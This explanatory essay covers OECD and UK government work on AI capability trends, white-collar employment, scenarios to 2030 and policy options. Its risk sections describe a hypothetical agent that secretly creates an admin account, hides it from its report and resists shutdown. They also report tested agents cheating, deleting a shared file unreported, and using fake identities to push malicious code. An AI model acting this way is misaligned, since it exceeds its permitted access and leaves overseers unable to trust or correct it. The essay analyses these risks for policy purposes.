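Office work may be messier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to treating a benchmark as a measure of work done, though it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

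The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and records how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects, but that score is more than a year old and a poor guide to today's models.

### What has happened to employment

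The changes in employment are much smaller and harder to explain. A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the actual number at around 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on the old trend, a shortfall of 4% to 5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

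The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings meant for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. That contrast is the study's best evidence that AI is connected to the gap, but Irwin and Brown note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing fits those causes at least as well, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around it.

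Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are even less informative, because they depend on what companies choose to announce. An executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, and a company that leaves posts empty instead of laying people off won't be counted.

AI may also affect pay before it affects jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to sort 321 occupations by their actual use of AI. They compared how wages and employment changed in high-use and low-use occupations after ChatGPT's release. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the high-use group, but they found no detectable effect on employment. The decline was larger, at 10.7%, for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change.

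This is nearly the opposite of what the 2023 exposure estimates might have led one to expect, since highly paid professionals stood out in them as highly exposed. The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths without AI, which is doubtful because the pandemic disrupted some occupations far more than others. The study's data also end in 2025, before much of the rise in AI's abilities. There is reasonable evidence that AI is reducing openings for beginners in some industries and perhaps holding down some wages, but nobody has yet established how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI.

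### Three views of 2030

The OECD's 2023 paper discusses the future mainly by listing concerns and citing a projection. It assumes rapid progress will continue and doesn't describe what governments should do if progress stalls. Two other government projects tried to cover that possibility.

The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. With more than 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how people use it, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible futures. The team removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. In its June 2026 update, the office added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty to separate how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs, a change that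 the evidence since 2023 supports. In the new "Augmented Growth" scenario, AI matches most people at most mental tasks and the labour market adapts, while in "Transformation Economy" similar technology displaces workers on a large scale.

In February 2026, the OECD published a later paper by Hobbs and colleagues, including Karine Perset, who co-wrote the 2023 paper (OECD, 2026). It describes four scenarios for AI development, from stalled to accelerated. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues estimate how long a software task AI could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030, and give a historical comparison.

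| Scenario | Software task length by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Two days here means 48 hours of work. The "continues" scenario assumes that the task length doubles every seven months. In the "slows" scenario each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in the "accelerates" scenario each takes 10% less time. The authors call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and the projections illustrative. The experts they consulted mostly expected progress between the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

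Of the three, only the 2026 OECD paper has numbers that a reader can easily check against new measurements. The British scenarios are meant for testing policies, and the office says the real future will contain elements of all of them, so no outcome in 2030 could prove the set wrong. In the 2023 summary, the claim that progress wouldn't soon slow could be tested and has proved correct, but the 7% can't be separated from everything else that affects the economy. Each of the four OECD scenarios could be proved wrong, but as a set they have a similar weakness to the British ones, because they range from a standstill to superhuman AI and have no probabilities attached.

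Progress in software has already exceeded the "stalls" scenario. The Government Office for Science gives a time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published its scenario paper, which is three times what "stalls" allows for 2030. Progress since then has also exceeded the faster scenarios. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, a doubling every seven months would give about 10 hours by November 2026, and the accelerating path would give about 11. METR has measured up to 27 hours, though its new tasks make the comparison inexact, and Hobbs and colleagues based their estimates on information up to October 2025. They also made separate estimates for six other kinds of task, including driving, where the distance a system could go without human help was doubling only about every 20 months.

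## Longer-term risks and the policy options offered

In its summary of the paper by Lorenz and colleagues, the OECD warns of "emergent behaviours" that developers did not foresee, including increased agency and power-seeking. Agency is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals over many steps without detailed human instruction. An AI agent that works for a day without help has far more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question. Power-seeking is a tendency to gain resources or influence because these help the system reach its goals. On its page about the risks of generative AI, the OECD adds that a system might pursue hidden sub-goals on the way to its main goal.

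### From agency to disempowerment

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to keep its website online. The agent notices that its password will expire in a month, after which it couldn't repair anything. It creates a second administrator account for itself and leaves this out of its report. Getting that account is a hidden sub-goal, and it gives the agent power that nobody meant it to have.

The agent can do this without any wish for power, because access is useful for almost any task. If, for illustration, it has a 90% chance of keeping the site up for a year without the account and a 97% chance with it, training that rewards only uptime will favour agents that create the account. Developers can penalise such behaviour, but only if they notice it. Staying on is useful too, since an agent that is off can't repair a website. In its 2024 chapter on the future of AI, the OECD cites Stuart Russell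 for the argument that machines might resist being switched off for this reason.

The OECD is concerned about small harms that build up across a society and appear late, when they are hard to reverse. If thousands of companies use similar AI agents, and the employees who understood the old systems have left, taking back control becomes difficult even after people see the need for it. The OECD calls the result "collective disempowerment", the gradual loss of human decision-making power to AI systems or to the few people who run them.

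People could also lose that power to AI that does exactly what they ask. A town council might let an AI system draft its budgets for ten years, until nobody on the staff can write one. The councillors would still vote on the budgets, but they could no longer judge them. The OECD warns that such dependence could do deep, long-term harm, and that a few multinational companies and governments may come to hold most AI resources. Training the largest models is so expensive that smaller firms mostly build on models they can't fully inspect. If the council's supplier changed its model, the council's budgets would change too. This route to disempowerment is more plausible than the one through power-seeking, because it requires no new behaviour from the technology.

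### How firmly the OECD put it

The OECD's summary says that the question of emergent behaviours "remains fiercely debated". It makes a stronger claim about increased agency, saying that the challenges "likely include" delayed, systemic harms. As evidence it mentions recent AI safety research without naming any. The OECD's interest in these risks predates ChatGPT. Its closed session in October 2022 was part of a wider project on "emerging global existential risks" (OECD, 2023).

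The summary also shows a picture from *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They put 25 characters in a small simulated town and used the language model behind ChatGPT to decide what each one did. A program stored the characters' experiences, retrieved the relevant ones and had the model make plans from them. When the researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the news spread among the others, and five of the twelve invited turned up.

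That is a modest form of agency, since nobody scripted the invitations. But the researchers supplied the goal and built the planning step, and no character gained power over the others. In 2023 the case that AI systems might seek power therefore rested mostly on reasoning like that in the website example. The OECD acknowledged in its 2024 chapter that research on such topics had few peer-reviewed articles and no standard definitions.

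### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

Many experts object that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) distracts from harms that AI already causes. According to the OECD, one member of its expert group said at a June 2024 meeting that big technology companies often drive such discussions to help secure funding. Other members thought the group should prepare for AGI because some experts and company leaders expected it by 2027 or sooner.

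In a 2023 survey, some of the group's members had already rated loss of control over AI as one of the most important risks, while others rated it as one of the least important. The OECD also calculated how much the ratings varied, because an average alone would have hidden this disagreement. If five people rate a risk at 10 and five at 0, the mean is 5, the same as if all ten had rated it 5.

The best reply to the objection is that waiting is also risky, because it is easier to avoid depending on a system than to stop depending on it later. Many precautions also help whether or not AGI arrives. For example, a test that catches an agent creating secret accounts protects a company today. The objection still applies to measures that would help only with a hypothetical future system, since they compete for the same money and staff. In the same survey, the experts ranked the lack of robust methods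 for aligning AI with human values among the most important risks. People who disagree about whether machines will escape human control can still agree that developers don't yet know how to make them reliably do what people want.

### What agents did in 2026

By 2026, the debate no longer had to rely on simulated parties. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

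Even the lowest rate matters when agents do many tasks. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks and each task is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is about 55%. But real work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these rates don't apply directly to office work.

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI said it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to get the code approved. The project's developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm,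 according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI said the test conditions did not reflect commercial use of the model.

Afterwards the institute searched around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also began to build real-time monitoring and finer network controls into future tests, iTnews reported.

AISI's findings are strong evidence of agency but much weaker evidence of power-seeking. The agents carried out long plans that nobody had spelled out for them, including plans to deceive a person. The fake identities come closest to power-seeking, because they were a way to gain influence over a developer, but they served one assigned task. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests and diagnosed "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of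 a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. To show that power-seeking is a lasting tendency, testers would have to find that a model gathers access it doesn't need for its task, or keeps it afterwards, across many kinds of work, which a cheating rate doesn't measure.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating might be an early sign of something worse. Anthropic's research from August 2026 provides some experimental support. It found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But a developer's good score on cheating doesn't guarantee that all its models will behave well. The seven lowest rates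 in Gray Swan's test all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models misbehaved in AISI's challenge.

### Five general policy options

According to Griffiths, the paper said that future risks might demand solutions on a "more systemic scale". Griffiths lists regulation, ethics frameworks, technical standards, audits, and strategies for model release and access. All five were already common proposals in 2023. Experts at the OECD's May 2023 roundtable had discussed most of these options in more detail and disagreed about how to use them. There is no evidence that the paper caused any of the later steps described here.

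**Regulation** requires lawmakers to set duties and give an authority the means to enforce them. Some of those who made written contributions to the roundtable opposed broad "horizontal" laws, which cover AI in every sector, because these could stifle innovation. They preferred "vertical" rules, under which a medical regulator, for example, would deal with a hospital's chatbot and a financial regulator with a bank's. Vertical rules can be more precise, but regulators have to write new ones for each new use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for vertical rules alone to work.

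The OECD reports that participants called weak enforcement the main challenge and doubted that fines alone would deter very profitable companies. One alternative they discussed was making companies delete models they had built with flawed data. The European Union has since chosen a broad law with several kinds of penalty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Losing access to European customers may be a greater threat to such a company than the fine.

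**Ethics frameworks** commit organisations to applying principles such as fairness and transparency in their own work. They are quick to adopt and can cover matters that no law has reached, but two companies can sign the same principle and do very different things without breaking a rule. The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which began in February 2025, is meant to narrow this gap by having organisations describe how they follow the process's code of conduct. The OECD published a working paper on their responses in September 2025. Published responses let outsiders compare companies, but companies have an obvious reason to describe their own conduct favourably.

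**Technical standards** specify how to build or test a system, so that results from different companies are comparable. Participants at the roundtable considered them crucial but noted that they rarely reflect global values. Language models, for example, were less accurate in languages other than English, which an English-only test would miss. Participants also pointed to healthcare, where evidence standards require developers of digital tools to show that their products work.

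Testers do not yet agree on what counts as cheating by an AI agent. In July 2026 AISI counted going outside the permitted scope of a test or breaking an explicit rule. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. An agent that deletes a colleague's file when no rule forbids it might therefore be cheating under Gray Swan's definition but not under AISI's. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts can miss cases. Until testers agree on such details, a law that limited cheating to "less than 1% of runs" would mean little.

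**Audits** are checks of a model, or the company behind it, by someone other than the developer. The usual difficulty is limited access, since many auditors can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, and cannot see its training data or internal workings. Such a check could easily miss a hidden sub-goal that appears only in rare circumstances.

Roundtable participants disagreed about whether to make evaluation compulsory. In written contributions, some warned against letting AI "panic" replace flexible oversight, while others argued that the possible harm was too great to trust developers to assess risks voluntarily. The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach. Under a White House accord, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*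 (2026). How much these audits reveal will depend on terms that the companies help to set. Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR, described in Anthropic's account of its test incidents, initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

Rules on release and access set who may use a model, when and in what form. A developer can keep a model to itself, give it to selected partners, offer it as an online service or publish it for anyone to download. Publication can't be undone, because people keep their copies. But downloadable models let small firms and independent researchers work without a large company's permission, so strict release rules could worsen the concentration of power that the OECD worries about. Experts told the OECD (2025) that governments should weigh these risks and benefits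 case by case.

At the roundtable, some participants wanted rules for applications rather than the underlying models. For example, a bank's chatbot would have to meet requirements on data and fairness, and the bank would then demand the same of its supplier. This approach works for known uses, but the rules apply too late if a model does damage during testing, as Mythos 5 tried to do. Other participants suggested combining both kinds of rule.

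Companies and governments now do some of this without a general law. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive cybersecurity work, and without the misuse filters built into its public model, Fable 5. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with its filters switched off and every action simulated, the model carried out more unsanctioned attacks than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model anyway. The filters may have justified that decision, but the case shows that testing before release is of limited use unless someone decides in advance which result would stop the release.

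Experts call such limits "thresholds". The OECD surveyed 166 experts about them in 2024 and received another 45 responses in a public consultation. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses one. A speed limit works because police can measure speed and danger rises with it, but the OECD reported that a large gap remained between what people could measure about AI and what they wanted to know.

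### From long lists to ten priorities

On 18 September 2023, the day the paper was published, the OECD's expert group was discussing a survey of 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions). Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve. An item that scored high on both was a "policy opportunity", while an important item that was hard to act on needed "heightened attention". Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score did not mean low priority.

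Some proposals lost support in this process. The members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful and that more controlled release might help. They considered liability rules, a duty for AI to identify itself to people, and "red lines" against certain uses to be among the most important solutions. By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and the OECD was preparing a report that would keep ten of each.

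It appeared on 14 November 2024 as the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). According to the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a blog post about the report, the ten priority risks are:

- sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between developers that put speed before safety
- AI objectives that don't match human intent
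- excessive concentration of power
- accidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments' failure to keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
- greater inequality

The ten policy priorities are:

- clear rules, especially on liability
- limits or bans on harmful uses
- disclosure of how developers build and test models
- risk management throughout a system's life
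- cooperation to slow unsafe races
- funding for safety research
- preparation of workers for disruption
- a stronger role for civil society
- prevention of excessive concentration of power
- policies aimed at specific benefits, in healthcare for example

These priorities are more useful to a government than the five general options. "Regulation" could mean many things, whereas a liability rule determines who pays when a system causes harm. If a thief used the website agent's secret account to get into customer records, the customers would need to know whether to sue the company that used the agent or the one that made it. The priorities also include fair competition and public digital resources as a response to concentrated power, which audits and technical standards can't address by themselves.

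The report is more cautious about power-seeking. None of its ten risks is called loss of control. The closest is objectives that don't match human intent, which the blog post illustrates with a hiring tool that repeats past discrimination, while also mentioning possible catastrophic consequences. This was a sensible way to handle a divided expert group, since a minister can act on the hiring tool without first taking a position on AGI. But improving the hiring tool would not help the minister judge whether an agent will respect its limits when it works alone for a day.

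The expert group met again on the day the report came out. Its members discussed agents and red lines as possible next subjects, but settled mainly on scenarios of what AI might be able to do. The OECD took this approach in its 2026 paper on AI trajectories.
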